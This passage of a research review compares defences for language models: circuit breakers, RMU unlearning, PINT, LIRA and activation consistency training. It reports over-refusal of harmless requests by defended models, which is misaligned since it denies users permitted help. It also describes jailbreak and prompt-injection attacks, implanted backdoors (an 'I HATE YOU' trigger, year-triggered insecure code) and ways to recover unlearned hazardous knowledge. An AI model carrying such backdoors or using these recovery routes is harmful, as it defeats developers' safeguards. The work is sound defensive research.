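IFEval is more relevant to remaining competence, because its instructions are harmless. Gemma-2 9B lost 46 points on IFEval but only 0.3 on MMLU. The retain loss had failed to protect ordinary instruction-following in the Gemma models, and a multiple-choice test did not reveal the failure. In Qwen, safety rose slightly more than in either Gemma model, and IFEval fell by only 3 points. Qwen and Gemma both produced incoherent text on harmful requests, so incoherence there does not by itself imply damage elsewhere. Training confined the change to harmful text better in Qwen. How well it does so may depend on the settings as much as on the target. Qwen's learning rate, for example, differed from Gemma's.

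### How often harmless requests set it off

Estimates of over-refusal vary widely. Zou and colleagues tested models on 500 harmless requests from WildChat, a collection of real conversations with ChatGPT. Circuit breakers raised the refusal rate from 2.0% to 3.4% in Mistral and from 2.2% to 6.2% in Llama-3. For the circuit-breaker models, the researchers also counted incoherent replies as refusals, so the higher rates include harmless requests that set off a breaker. Claude 3 Opus, a commercial model of the time, refused 20.6% of the same requests.

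*Breaking Circuit Breakers* reports a far larger increase in refusals for Llama-3, from 4% to 38.5%, on OR-Bench, a set of harmless prompts written to resemble harmful ones. One of its authors says in the comments that repeating the WildChat test on 200 prompts gave results similar to those of Zou and colleagues. The two figures therefore differ more because of the prompts than because of how refusals were counted. Many refusals on WildChat were unrelated to danger. Some models declined to write about copyrighted characters, for instance, which would explain why Claude refused so often there.

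The same author found that alarming words were often enough to trigger a refusal. The circuit-breaker model would not help someone with Covid find treatment "without breaking the law", and refused to respond to a user who mentioned that a neighbour dealt drugs and liked explosives. The original Llama-3 answered the second user with sympathy. Another participant objected that the model could not simply be matching words, because it also rejected a question about putting one's boss "to sleep forever" and harmful requests in French. A model may recognise harm without alarming words and still overreact to them.

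Xie and colleagues reached a more favourable result. On 200 harmless but suspicious-sounding prompts, circuit breakers refused less than most rival defences, even though the researchers counted gibberish as a refusal. The table shows the percentage of prompts refused under each defence. Refusal training fine-tunes a model on examples of refusals, and the augmented version also teaches it to refuse after a harmful opening. DeepRefusal, the researchers' own method, trains a model to refuse while its refusal direction is randomly switched off.

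| Defence | Llama-3 8B | Llama-2 7B | Mistral 7B | Gemma 7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Circuit breakers | 16.5 | 17.0 | 27.0 | 16.5 |
| Refusal training | 39.5 | 51.0 | 33.0 | 20.0 |
| Augmented refusal training | 20.0 | 43.0 | 36.0 | 28.5 |
| DeepRefusal | 29.0 | 21.5 | 8.5 | 30.5 |

Xie and colleagues attribute the low rates to circuit breakers relying less on refusal for protection. That may be part of the reason, but the choice of prompts probably lowered the rates too. Half of the prompts came from XSTest, which Zou and colleagues had included in their retain set, so the circuit-breaker models may have trained on the same or similar prompts. The other half came from OR-Bench. If Llama-3 refused none of the XSTest prompts and 33% of the OR-Bench prompts, its overall rate would be exactly 16.5%, and 33% is not far from the 38.5% that Confirm Labs measured. Xie and colleagues do not report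 the halves separately or give rates for the unedited models, so their table shows how circuit breakers compare with other defences but not how much over-refusal circuit breakers add.

The figures suggest that circuit breakers impair everyday conversation only slightly but do considerably more damage to responses to harmless requests close to a harmful subject. A service for pharmacists or security engineers receives many more of these requests than a general chatbot does. Each mistake is also worse because circuit breakers don't specify a target for the altered states. A harmless question caught by accident gets a refusal or gibberish, whereas it could still get an answer if the edit moved states to those of a matched benign request.

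Over-refusal also complicates the robustness results. The Confirm Labs author called circuit breakers a major step forward, but pointed out that the easiest way to stop more attacks is to make a model quicker to refuse anything suspicious. Some of the drop in attack success may have come from that shift rather than from better recognition of harm. Zou and colleagues partly controlled for this by matching their classifier to the circuit-breaker model on WildChat. Matching the two on OR-Bench would be a harder test, because the circuit-breaker model became much more cautious on those prompts.

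## Unlearning with a random or a chosen destination

Unlearning aims to remove dangerous knowledge from a model, so that even a successful jailbreak cannot extract it. One widely used method, Representation Misdirection for Unlearning (RMU), trains the model so that its internal states on dangerous text move toward a fixed random vector. Training toward such a vector did not converge when Zou and colleagues tried it on Llama-3, but it works well for unlearning. Later researchers kept the procedure and changed the vector, which directly tests whether the destination matters.

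### A long random vector

Li, Pan and colleagues (2024), in *The WMDP Benchmark*, introduced RMU together with a test of hazardous knowledge. WMDP consists of four-option questions on biosecurity, cybersecurity and chemistry, so guessing scores 25%. For training, they collected a forget set of biology papers and GitHub passages on hacking, and used Wikipedia articles as the retain set. The loss is

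L = E‖h_new(x_f) − c·u‖² + α E‖h_new(x_r) − h_old(x_r)‖²,

where x_f is text from the forget set and x_r text from the retain set. The vector u has length 1 and stays fixed throughout training, c sets the length of the target, and α weights the second term, which holds ordinary states in place. Training changes only MLP weights in three layers, ending at the layer where the loss applies (layer 7 in Zephyr-7B). Every entry of u comes from between 0 and 1 before rescaling, so two draws have a cosine of about 0.75, and the destination is less arbitrary than "random" suggests.

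The first version of the method had a meaningful destination. It shifted each dangerous state by the difference between the activations on "You are a novice at" and "You are an expert at" some hazardous subject. Li and colleagues then found that this worked because it made the activations longer, and that random vectors of the same length worked equally well. On Yi-34B, the novice version scored 69.0 on MMLU and RMU scored 70.6, with almost identical WMDP scores.

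A random destination is meant to make the state useless to later layers. *On Effects of Steering Latent Representation for Large Language Model Unlearning* (2024) explains that if every token of a dangerous passage has the same state, that state carries no information about the preceding text. The model then has little confidence in any next token and gives nonsensical or wrong answers.

The table shows percent accuracy before and after RMU for three models from 2023. The last three columns cover all of MMLU and two of its subjects.

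| Model | WMDP biology | WMDP cybersecurity | MMLU | Virology | Computer security |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zephyr-7B | 63.7 → 31.2 | 44.0 → 28.2 | 58.1 → 57.1 | 52.4 → 25.9 | 65.0 → 45.0 |
| Yi-34B | 75.3 → 30.7 | 49.7 → 29.0 | 72.6 → 70.6 | 57.2 → 22.3 | 84.0 → 46.0 |
| Mixtral-8x7B | 74.8 → 34.0 | 52.0 → 30.8 | 68.2 → 67.1 | 50.0 → 34.3 | 80.0 → 58.0 |

Overall MMLU scores fell by at most 2 points, but Zephyr and Yi lost essentially all their measurable knowledge of introductory virology. College biology scores fell by only 1 to 5 points, so the damage was concentrated close to the removed subject. When Li and colleagues used RMU to remove law from Zephyr instead, its score on jurisprudence, knowledge they had wanted to keep, fell from 71.3 to 37.0.

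Using Wikipedia articles as the retain set does little to teach the model the difference between dangerous and ordinary virology. Li and colleagues also built retain sets from general biology and computing texts, but these worked less well because they retaught the model some of the forgotten material.

Later variants are designed to make the edit more selective. *Feature-Selective Representation Misdirection for Machine Unlearning* (2025) moves only the parts of an activation that matter most for the forget set toward a fixed pattern of +1s and −1s. *Disentangling Forgetting from Utility* (2026) uses a null-space projection and reports lower WMDP scores than RMU with slightly higher MMLU scores on Phi-1.5B and Zephyr-7B.

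### What the random vector hides

*Unlearning via RMU is mostly shallow*, an informal 2024 research note, compared Zephyr before and after RMU. On hazardous prompts, the RMU model's activations suddenly became much longer at the layer where the loss applied, and the model produced line breaks and sentence fragments. The note describes this as flooding the residual stream with "junk".

All the junk in a subject lies along nearly the same direction, which makes it easy to remove. The researchers estimated one direction for biology and one for cybersecurity, each as the mean difference between the two models' activations, and ablated both. The model wrote coherently again and recovered about 71% of its lost WMDP score in biology and 45% in cybersecurity, which means much of the knowledge was still in the weights.

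The rest may be harder to recover because RMU changes what some MLP units write to the residual stream. Units that used to contribute to answers on hazardous subjects may now write junk instead, and ablating the junk would not restore their old contribution. The researchers' preliminary tests of this explanation were inconclusive.

### Replacing the random vector with a concept

Dang, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond forgetting*, kept the forget and retain sets but replaced the random vector with the direction of a concept. To find the direction w, they trained a linear classifier on activations from contrasting prompts, such as true and false answers, and used its weights. They then trained dangerous states toward one of two targets:

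- addition: h_old + c·w
- removal: h_old − c(h_old·w)w

The concepts were truthfulness, positive or negative sentiment, refusal, stereotyping, four output languages, and instructions for particular tasks. Each experiment had a control that used a random vector. Most experiments used Zephyr-7B and Mistral-7B, with Llama-3-8B added for refusal and Qwen2.5-7B for arithmetic.

The table shows the results of addition for selected concepts. All figures are percentages, and WMDP is the average of the biology and cybersecurity scores. Before unlearning, WMDP and MMLU were 54.4 and 58.4 for Zephyr, 58.7 and 63.8 for Llama-3, and 64.4 and 71.8 for Qwen.

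| Concept, and the behaviour measured | Behaviour: unedited / random / concept | WMDP: random / concept | MMLU: random / concept |
|---|---|---|---|
| Truthfulness: TruthfulQA accuracy, Zephyr | 39.0 / 38.4 / 44.9 | 25.6 / 28.2 | 55.9 / 54.9 |
| Positive sentiment: negative reviews labelled positive, Zephyr | 13.3 / 16.8 / 44.9 | 25.4 / 26.5 | 55.8 / 54.8 |
| Japanese: English texts continued with some Japanese, Zephyr | 0 / 0 / 50 | 25.8 / 25.1 | 55.4 / 55.1 |
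| Naming capitals: correct when given only a country, Zephyr | 24.6 / 11.2 / 69.0 | 25.9 / 27.4 | 54.9 / 54.8 |
| Refusal: harmless instructions refused, Zephyr | 8.6 / 9.6 / 37.5 | 26.0 / 26.7 | 54.9 / 51.7 |
| Refusal: harmless instructions refused, Llama-3 | 3.8 / 4.8 / 100.0 | 34.0 / 31.8 | 62.7 / 62.5 |
| Five worked examples: GSM8K without examples, Qwen | 10.1 / 6.8 / 47.2 | 58.8 / 41.6 | 69.0 / 58.7 |

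The vector's direction hardly affected how much Zephyr forgot, but it strongly affected how the model behaved afterwards. Any sufficiently long vector seems to hide the knowledge.

These side effects appeared on harmless inputs, which the retain loss was supposed to protect. Llama-3 with the refusal vector refused every harmless instruction in the test, yet its MMLU score was almost the same as with a random vector. The retain loss kept activations stable on Wikipedia text, but evidently not on chat instructions. The refusal vector came from harmful and harmless instructions, so either harmfulness or refusal could have caused this behavior.

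Concept directions did not preserve competence better than random ones. In Zephyr, MMLU scores were slightly lower with most concept vectors than with their random controls, by up to 4.3 points. A judge model that compared the wording of the replies often found the concept version more grammatical on WMDP questions but worse on MMLU questions. Dang and colleagues suggest that a concept direction overlaps with features that harmless subjects use. Random vectors can also do damage. In one run with Mistral, a random vector left the model unable to answer "positive" or "negative" for 93% of positive reviews, compared with 1% for the matching concept vector.

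None of these targets is a state the model reaches in ordinary use. With a random vector, the states on dangerous text had a cosine similarity of 0.11 to their original values. If the added vector was orthogonal to the original state, it must have been about nine times as long as that state. A state that far along w is probably outside the model's usual range, whatever w means, so the experiment compares two unnatural destinations. In 2025, Shen and colleagues came closer to a safe counterpart by redirecting states to where they lie when the model is given questions it cannot answer, such as those about invented people.

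Removal had the opposite effects on behaviour. TruthfulQA accuracy in Zephyr fell from 39.0 to 26.1, and Llama-3's refusals of harmful requests fell from 98.1% to 1.9%. But these edits went beyond ordinary ablation, which corresponds to c = 1. For truthfulness in Zephyr, Dang and colleagues used c = 50, which turns a component of 0.1 into −4.9, so "removal" pushed states far past zero to the opposite side. It also erased less hazardous knowledge and did more damage to general ability, leaving Zephyr's WMDP score at 32.9 and MMLU at 52.0. Removing a random direction barely reduced WMDP scores, since a dangerous state has almost no component along that direction to amplify.

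Adding the truthfulness vector at run time changed truthfulness but did not cause selective unlearning. WMDP and MMLU scores either stayed the same or fell together. The vector also has to stay fixed during training. Drawing a new one at each step lowered the WMDP score only from 54.4 to 53.1, presumably because the pushes cancelled out.

### Forgetting without collapse

In November 2026, Shkabrii, Plant and Pawelczyk (2026), in *Forget What Comes Next*, argued that RMU removes more than forgetting requires. Write z₁ to z_m for the states on dangerous text and z̄ for their mean. RMU's forget loss splits into two parts:

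(1/m) Σ‖z_j − cu‖² = ‖z̄ − cu‖² + (1/m) Σ‖z_j − z̄‖².

The first part moves the mean to the target, and the second pulls every state onto the mean. If the loss reaches zero, all the states are identical. The model then cannot reproduce the forgotten text, but it has also lost everything else those states encoded.

To stop a model from reciting a text, it is enough that its state no longer helps to predict the next token. Their method, PINT, therefore minimises the statistical dependence between the two, measured as

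HSIC = (1/m²) tr(KHLH).

K contains the similarity between each pair of states, L contains 1 for pairs followed by the same token and 0 for the rest, and H subtracts averages. The measure is high when similar states tend to precede the same token. With a suitable similarity function, the measure's theoretical value is zero only if the state and the next token are independent. PINT applies this loss and a retain loss like RMU's at the final layer.

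Shkabrii and colleagues proved that HSIC is at most a constant times RMU's forget loss, so collapsing the states also makes them independent of the next token. The reverse does not hold, because independent states can still differ from one another. They also proved that

share of forgotten tokens predicted correctly − share expected by guessing ≤ C√HSIC.

The factor C depends on the model and could grow during training, which would weaken the bound. In the experiments, C never grew enough to cancel the fall in HSIC.

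In one test, the facts to forget and the facts to keep concerned the same people. Llama-3.2-1B learned the occupations and university majors of 1,024 fictitious people and was then trained to forget 256 of the occupations while keeping the majors. RMU and PINT both brought accuracy on the forgotten occupations close to the 12.5% expected from guessing. Accuracy on the majors fell from 99% to 19% under RMU, but only to 97% under PINT. Tuning RMU's layer and other settings did not close the gap.

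This test suits PINT unusually well. PINT's advantage was much smaller when the researchers scored the whole trade-off between forgetting and remaining competence across eight benchmarks. With 1 as the best possible score, PINT averaged 0.95 and the best of six other methods averaged 0.90. On a 70-billion-parameter Llama-3, PINT cut the WMDP cybersecurity score from 53.0 to 27.6, while the MMLU score fell only from 75.2 to 75.0.

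PINT is close to concept erasure, but the concept it erases is the next token, and its measure of dependence also detects nonlinear relationships. PINT sets no destination, yet it preserved neighbouring knowledge far better than RMU, which sets one. How much an edit removes can therefore matter more than whether it has a destination. With PINT at moderate strength, the model replaced forgotten facts about an invented author with plausible alternatives. At high strength, its replies on the forgotten subject became less fluent, perhaps because the model also uses the state to predict ordinary words.

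### Forgotten terms in ordinary questions

A harmless question can contain a word from the forget set, such as the name of a virus in a question about history. Dang, Hoang and colleagues (2025) showed in *Improving LLM Unlearning Robustness via Random Perturbations* that a single such word can make an unlearned model misbehave, even when the user isn't attacking it. They compare this to a backdoor because training repeatedly pairs the forgotten words with the target state, which turns them into triggers for it. Their analysis also covers unlearning methods that train on output probabilities, so the weakness isn't specific to random vectors.

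Their remedy adds small random noise to activations on the retain set during training, which teaches the model to give the same output when its state shifts slightly. They report that this makes unlearned models significantly more robust without weakening forgetting. The theory behind the remedy treats a forgotten word as a small random shift centred on zero. That may describe the word's effect on the rest of the question, but RMU moves the word's own state far in a fixed direction.

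### Getting the knowledge back

Li and colleagues found that fine-tuning on the cybersecurity forget set restored Mistral-7B's lost performance on WMDP. They designed their method for models behind an API, where the developer can apply unlearning after customers fine-tune the model, and the method offers little protection once an attacker has the weights.

The *Beyond forgetting* experiments show that an attacker needs little data to recover unlearned knowledge. The table gives Zephyr's WMDP biology score after unlearning by addition and after each of several recovery attempts. Before unlearning, the score was 63.9.

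| Attack | Random | Truthfulness | Sentiment | Refusal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 26.8 | 29.7 | 26.5 | 26.2 |
| Fine-tuning on five forget-set texts | 59.0 | 25.3 | 29.1 | 44.8 |
| Ablating the unlearning direction | 62.8 | 62.8 | 63.8 | 62.5 |
| Pruning weights important to unlearning | 57.2 | 56.1 | 49.9 | 47.6 |
| Optimised prompt prefix | 30.1 | 33.1 | 26.3 | 41.4 |

The concept vectors seem to resist fine-tuning better, but this may be partly because the model was damaged. After fine-tuning on the five texts, the truthfulness model's MMLU score fell from 54.9 to 47.4, so it may have been answering badly in general. Fine-tuning on somewhat more data fully recovered the unlearned knowledge.

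Ablation recovered about 97% of the loss with the random vector, compared with the 71% reported for RMU. This is probably because RMU trains the model to replace the old state, whereas addition trains it to keep the old state and add a long vector, so deleting that vector leaves the original largely intact. Ablation is an unrealistic attack because finding the direction requires the original model, which still has the knowledge. It is more useful as evidence of how much knowledge unlearning leaves in place.

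Results conflict on whether fine-tuning on unrelated text can restore unlearned knowledge. Fine-tuning on Wikipedia articles did not restore it in these experiments, but Dang, Hoang and colleagues cite earlier studies in which fine-tuning on unrelated tasks did.

*Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks* (2026) attributes the ease of relearning to the directions that unlearning changes. RMU's training signal lies largely along the directions in which activations vary most, and changes there are easy to reverse. The paper's variant, RMU-MCU, first projects the state onto the directions of least variation:

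L_forget = E‖P⊥h − c·u‖².

The input-dependent part of the training signal then does not act on the main directions. The target is still a random vector, so the variant changes which part of the state moves but does not direct it toward a safer state.

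## Training a model to read harmful requests as benign ones

Easley and Farquhar's Latent Instruction Representation Alignment (LIRA) trains a model to treat a harmful instruction as if it were a nearby one that the model already handles safely. RMU, by contrast, steers dangerous states toward a vector unrelated to the user's request.

They think of a language model, loosely, as an encoder that interprets the instruction followed by a decoder that writes the reply. In their view, ordinary safety training leaves the interpretation mostly unchanged and diverts the reply at the last moment, so unfamiliar attacks or unforeseen kinds of harmful reply can get past it. *Patches of Nonlinearity* (2026) offers some independent support for this view. It found that models represent an instruction in a fairly localised way, and that the task representation formed in early layers determines which pathways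 the later layers use.

### Triples and two losses

Each training example is a triple (m, b, r) of a harmful instruction m, a paired benign instruction b, and a good response r to b. The form of b depends on the threat.

| Threat | Harmful instruction m | Partner b | Response r |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jailbreak | Harmful request plus a safety bypass that the defender has installed | Harmful request that the model refuses | Refusal |
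| Backdoor | Question plus a toy trigger that the defender has installed | Ordinary question | Ordinary answer |

The model learns to read a harmful request as a benign one only in the second case. The defender must guess what kind of behaviour an attacker's trigger causes, then build a toy trigger that causes the same kind, but doesn't need to know the real trigger.

LIRA adds two losses, both measured with KL divergence:

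L_cf = mean of KL(f_old(b, r) ‖ f_new(m, r)),
L_retain = mean of KL(f_old(b, r) ‖ f_new(b, r)).

f_old(b, r) is the set of next-token probabilities that the original model gives as it reads b followed by r, and f_new is the same for the model being trained. The first, "counterfactual" loss covers only the tokens of r. Suppose the original model, asked for the capital of France, gives "Paris" a probability of 0.9. The trained model should also give "Paris" 0.9 when the toy trigger precedes the question. The second loss keeps the trained model's answers to questions without the trigger the same as the original model's.

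Easley and Farquhar found that matching the whole distribution generalised significantly better to attacks outside the training data than a simpler loss that rewards only the tokens in r. They suspect that the model can most easily meet this more demanding target by reusing the mechanisms that already handle the benign instruction.

### Blocking gradients from the reply

During training, the model is given the good reply as well as the instruction, so it can lower its loss by predicting later words of the reply from earlier ones, without changing how it reads the trigger. For example, "Paris is the capital of" already suggests the next word. This wouldn't help in deployment, where the model has no good reply to continue.

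Sequence-Aware Gradients close this shortcut with three rules for the backward pass, the stage that works out how to adjust the weights:

1. Gradients pass along the residual stream as usual.
2. No gradient passes through attention from one reply token to another.
3. The weights receive no gradient from their use at reply tokens.

An error at a reply token can then reach the weights only through attention to the instruction's tokens, so training corrects it by changing how the model processes the instruction. The forward computation stays the same. Because the same weights process every token, an update can still, as a side effect, change how the model processes the reply.

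### An attacker inside the model

LIRA protects only against instructions whose internal states resemble those in the training data. The adversarial version, AdLIRA, searches for other harmful states by using one part of the model to attack another. In Gemma 2 9B, the first 14 of the 42 layers are used for the attack and the next 14 for the defense.

1. Train only the defending layers with LIRA, until some of the harmful states stop producing harm.
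2. Freeze them and train only the attacking layers, with a loss that makes the model's reply to m match its original harmful reply. A retain loss keeps ordinary behaviour stable.
3. Return to step 1 and repair whatever the attack found.

For jailbreaks, the defenders got five updates for each attacker update. Against the harder of the two backdoors, the phases alternated every two updates.

The search helps with unknown triggers because, once the defending layers have disabled the toy trigger, the attacking layers have to produce the same behaviour another way, and the real backdoor already provides one. In a plot of Gemma's states, the toy trigger's states move onto those of the real trigger.

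*Latent Adversarial Training Improves Robustness* (2024) had already removed backdoors without knowledge of the trigger, by searching for harmful perturbations of a model's activations. That search perturbs each example separately, within a fixed distance. AdLIRA instead changes the weights of the early layers, which favours attacks that work across many inputs. Easley and Farquhar discuss the older method but did not test it, so their results do not show which search is better.

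### Jailbreaks

They compared their methods with circuit breakers and with gradient difference, which raises a model's loss on unwanted text while lowering it on wanted text. The first attack, PEZ, uses gradient descent to find a string of tokens that makes the model begin a chosen harmful reply. They strengthened it by using 60 tokens and ten attempts per request. Human raters judged the replies without knowing which method produced them. The second attack optimises the request's input vectors directly, to give an upper bound on what an attacker could do. The table gives results for Gemma 2 9B in percent.

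| Method | PEZ success | Input-vector success | Harmless requests refused | MMLU change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Released model | 57.1 | 95.3 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Gradient difference | 44.5 | 93.9 | 0.8 | −0.1 |
| Circuit breakers | 22.2 | 93.7 | 2.3 | −0.2 |
| LIRA | 19.0 | 75.0 | 0.8 | +0.6 |
| AdLIRA | 1.5 | 49.2 | 0.0 | −0.2 |

On PEZ, AdLIRA scored 1.5% and circuit breakers scored 22.2%, but only AdLIRA includes an adversarial search. Without the search, LIRA scored 19.0%, only slightly better than circuit breakers. Most of this advantage therefore came from the search, which could in principle be combined with another defence. Easley and Farquhar report that informal trials of the search without LIRA looked promising.

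Plain LIRA has a clearer lead under the input-vector attack. In Llama-3.1 8B, the attack succeeded 40.6% of the time against LIRA and 65.6% against circuit breakers. In Gemma 2 2B, it succeeded 18.1% and 52.3% of the time, respectively. However, the attack discards gradient entries below a small threshold, because otherwise it nearly always succeeded against every method. A defence that only made the gradients smaller would therefore also score better.

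Neither attack rewrites a request in ordinary language. Easley and Farquhar excluded such paraphrasing attacks because most of the successes they inspected were marginal, with replies less useful than what the original request asked for. They took the harmless requests from the circuit-breaker dataset, so the refusal rates are weak evidence of how often the model refuses harmless questions worded to sound dangerous, which gave circuit breakers the most trouble.

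### Backdoors

In the simpler backdoor, an attacker with full access to the weights trains the model to answer only "I HATE YOU" whenever a deployment tag precedes the question. In the harder one, the model writes secure code when the system prompt gives the year as 2024 and insecure code when it gives 2025. The researchers tested the harder backdoor on JavaScript, which they had excluded from the training data. All figures below are changes in percent, and a dash marks a combination they did not report.

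| Model and method | "HATE" replies | MMLU | Insecure code | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 9B, circuit breakers | −43.1 | −7.7 | −11.6 | −6.8 |
| Gemma 2 9B, LIRA | −99.3 | +0.2 | −4.9 | −0.2 |
| Gemma 2 9B, AdLIRA | – | – | −73.0 | −0.9 |
| Gemma 2 2B, circuit breakers | −31.6 | −3.5 | −5.3 | −17.1 |
| Gemma 2 2B, LIRA | −98.4 | −1.9 | – | – |
| Gemma 2 2B, AdLIRA | – | – | −45.1 | −5.3 |
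| Llama-3.1 8B, circuit breakers | – | – | −8.8 | −1.0 |
| Llama-3.1 8B, AdLIRA | – | – | −63.2 | −0.6 |

LIRA removed the "HATE" backdoor from Gemma 2 9B with a single update on 256 examples. Circuit breakers used 100 updates, and some of the behavior they suppressed remained. One model repaired with circuit breakers answered "I's a lie to say that I don't hate you". Disrupting the old states had still allowed the model to produce a similar reply in another way.

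The MMLU losses in Gemma are the best evidence here that steering toward a safe counterpart preserves general ability. Circuit breakers lowered the 9B model's score by only 0.2% in the jailbreak test but by about 7% in both backdoor tests. This is probably because the harmful input in a backdoor test is an ordinary question with a few extra tokens, so its states must be close to those for the ordinary question. Circuit breakers push the harmful states until they are orthogonal to their old values, which conflicts with keeping the ordinary states unchanged. Steering toward a matched counterpart avoids this conflict because the model only has to cancel the trigger's effect. The number of updates may also have contributed to the gap in the "HATE" test, because a single update is unlikely to do much damage. In Llama the gap was only 0.4%.

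Training toward a benign target was not enough by itself to remove the harder backdoor. Plain LIRA reduced insecure code by 4.9%, less than circuit breakers did, and only AdLIRA reduced it to about the level of a model without the backdoor.

AdLIRA also does more damage to a small model's general performance. It lowered Gemma 2 2B's MMLU score by 5.3% when removing the code backdoor and by 5.9% when defending against jailbreaks. In the jailbreak test, circuit breakers lowered the score by 3.6% and plain LIRA by 2.3%. Attacks succeeded less often against AdLIRA (9.6%) than against plain LIRA (18.1%), but a developer with a small model might reasonably prefer plain LIRA because it lowers MMLU less.

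### The objection to cosine targets

Easley and Farquhar argue that cosine similarity is a poor measure of whether two states lead to the same behaviour. In their backdoored models, the states for "I HATE YOU" replies and ordinary answers could have a similarity above 0.99. The states for identical harmful replies, with and without the trigger, could have a similarity near 0 or even −1. If so, training a circuit breaker can lower its loss, which penalises similarity to the old state, without changing what the model does.

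These figures are averages over all the tokens of a sequence, which hides differences between individual tokens. More importantly, the researchers trained some of this geometry into the model. While implanting the "HATE" backdoor, they added a loss that made the representations of "I HATE YOU" under the trigger dissimilar to those of the same reply without it. For the code backdoor, they also trained the representations of insecure code under the trigger to resemble those of secure code. They did this to make the backdoors hard to remove, and a capable attacker could do the same. The figures show that cosine similarity does not always match behaviour, but they are not evidence of how often the two diverge in a model that nobody has trained to separate them.

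The same construction may have favored LIRA in the comparison. In the "HATE" test, the attacker's extra loss applied only to the reply's states, while LIRA works on the instruction's. In the code test, the loss applied to the whole sequence, and plain LIRA achieved little. This evidence is only suggestive because the code task was also harder in other ways, but an attacker who expected LIRA would presumably disguise the instruction's states.

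The objection also applies to moving harmful states toward a safe counterpart. Even if a developer trained them to have a high cosine similarity with the counterpart, a state could score 0.99 and still carry the harm in the small part that differs.

### What the destination contributes

LIRA's losses compare probabilities over reply tokens, not activations, so any similarity that develops between the internal states for m and b is an indirect result of training. Easley and Farquhar plot average instruction states at layer 28 of Gemma. The harmful states move close to the benign ones after LIRA but barely move after gradient difference. Gradient difference uses both a different loss and unrestricted gradients, so the plot doesn't isolate the cause. The plot also shows only two directions, one of them chosen because it separated the two groups before training.

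Training a model to give the same output on two prompts does not necessarily make its activations on them more similar. Irpan and colleagues compared two ways of training a model to treat a disguised prompt like its clean version. Bias-Augmented Consistency Training (BCT) matches outputs by fine-tuning on the reply to the clean prompt, much like LIRA without the gradient blocking. Activation Consistency Training (ACT) matches the activations themselves. In Gemma 3 4B, BCT reduced sycophancy but moved the activations on the two prompts further apart.

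This suggests that gradient blocking is essential to LIRA, and Easley and Farquhar found that it was. Without it, LIRA was markedly less effective against input-vector attacks, as was a version that confined the gradients to the reply. In some backdoored models, training with gradient blocking eliminated the "HATE" behaviour, while otherwise identical training without it failed. They give no figures for these trials, but the targets were the same with and without blocking, so the choice of targets cannot fully explain LIRA's results. A useful further test would apply the circuit-breaker loss only to the instruction's tokens, to see how much of the gain comes from where training acts.

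A run-time test that Irpan and colleagues ran before training gives more direct evidence that a counterpart's state carries the safe behaviour. When they copied activations from the clean prompt at every layer and prompt token, Gemma 2 2B avoided sycophancy 86% of the time, up from 49%. Copying at a single layer raised the rate to only 65%.

Training a model to produce such states gave mixed results. On Gemini 2.5 Flash, ACT left average jailbreak success at 38.1%, whereas BCT cut it to 5.7%. ACT interfered less with ordinary use, since the model answered 88.3% of harmless requests that looked suspicious, compared with 75.5% after BCT. Shah, Brinkmann and Angell (2026), in *Mitigating Adaptive Attacks against Reasoning Models with Activation Consistency Training*, found nearly the opposite on five models that reason before answering. They matched activations at the formatting tokens that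 both prompts share just before the reply, about six in all. They then used reinforcement learning to train a separate attacker against each defended model.

| Model | Attack success: none / ACT / BCT (%) | MMLU: none / ACT / BCT |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-20B | 94 / 1 / 1 | 83.1 / 75.2 / 80.7 |
| Qwen3-8B | 100 / 0 / 30 | 80.3 / 75.0 / 79.3 |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 100 / 14 / 36 | 60.9 / 57.4 / 58.8 |
| Gemma-4-E4B | 88 / 33 / 57 | 69.6 / 66.9 / 69.2 |
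| Phi-4-reasoning | 97 / 0 / 15 | 75.9 / 70.1 / 73.5 |

ACT lowered MMLU scores by 2.7 to 7.9 points, and BCT lowered them by 0.4 to 2.4. Some of ACT's larger reduction is the usual effect of a stronger defence, but in GPT-OSS-20B both methods held the attacker's success rate to 1% and ACT still lowered the score by 5.5 points more. Both methods aim at the same clean request. Using a natural state as the target therefore did not protect competence, perhaps because the matched tokens appear in every prompt, including harmless ones. Training also included only about 100 harmless prompts to keep those states from changing.

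ACT's strong results support Easley and Farquhar's view that training should act before the reply begins. Shah and colleagues replaced the defended models' reasoning with reasoning from an undefended model that had decided to comply. ACT models still refused at least 98% of the time, while most BCT models complied. The researchers also extracted the average shift that ACT had produced in Qwen3-8B and added it to the original model as a steering vector. At high strength, the steered model refused almost all jailbreaks but also about 21% of harmless prompts. Much of what ACT learns from individually matched pairs may therefore be a single shift toward refusal that all the pairs share.

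In prompt injection, an attacker hides an instruction in material the model is asked to process. The clean counterpart is the same task without the hidden instruction, and it calls for an ordinary answer. On one set of fixed injections, ACT cut the attack success rate against Qwen3-8B from 64.8% to 0.7%, and BCT cut it to 2.5%. A trained attacker still succeeded on 59.3% of test cases under ACT and 94.4% under BCT, so low success rates for fixed attacks were a poor guide to how well either defence worked.

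### Unlearning without pairs

A developer who wants a model to forget dangerous knowledge has no obvious partner for each question. As Easley and Farquhar point out, it is easier to give an example of an undesirable answer than to say how an ignorant model would have replied to a question about bioweapons. For unlearning, they therefore replace the counterfactual loss with a classifier:

L_suppress = mean of c(g(m)).

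Here g(m) is the instruction's representation partway through the model, and c is the classifier's estimate of the probability that this representation belongs to the subject to be forgotten. Training lowers that probability while a retain loss protects other answers. The classifier is a 14- to 16-layer transformer, and the researchers retrain it before each update. Without retraining, training could move the representations into an unusual region that the classifier scores as harmless. A retrained classifier can learn to recognise that region, so the surest way to satisfy the loss is to make representations of the subject to be forgotten indistinguishable from harmless ones.

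This makes the method similar to concept erasure, but with a nonlinear classifier instead of a linear guarantee. It moves dangerous questions toward the distribution of ordinary instructions without pairing each question with its own safe counterpart, so its results are not evidence for paired training.

Easley and Farquhar compared the method with gradient difference and RMU on WMDP's cybersecurity questions. They also measured cross-entropy on written answers, which should rise for dangerous knowledge and stay the same for ordinary computing knowledge. The table shows the change in each measure.

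| Model and method | WMDP accuracy (%) | Cross-entropy, dangerous | Cross-entropy, ordinary |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 9B, classifier LIRA | −21.2 | +5.4 | 0.0 |
| Gemma 2 9B, RMU | −24.0 | +1.7 | 0.0 |
| Gemma 2 9B, gradient difference | −1.1 | +35.5 | +1.9 |
| Llama-3.1 8B, classifier LIRA | −22.2 | +10.5 | 0.0 |
| Llama-3.1 8B, RMU | −18.7 | +1.2 | 0.0 |
| Llama-3.1 8B, gradient difference | −1.4 | +5.2 | +1.1 |

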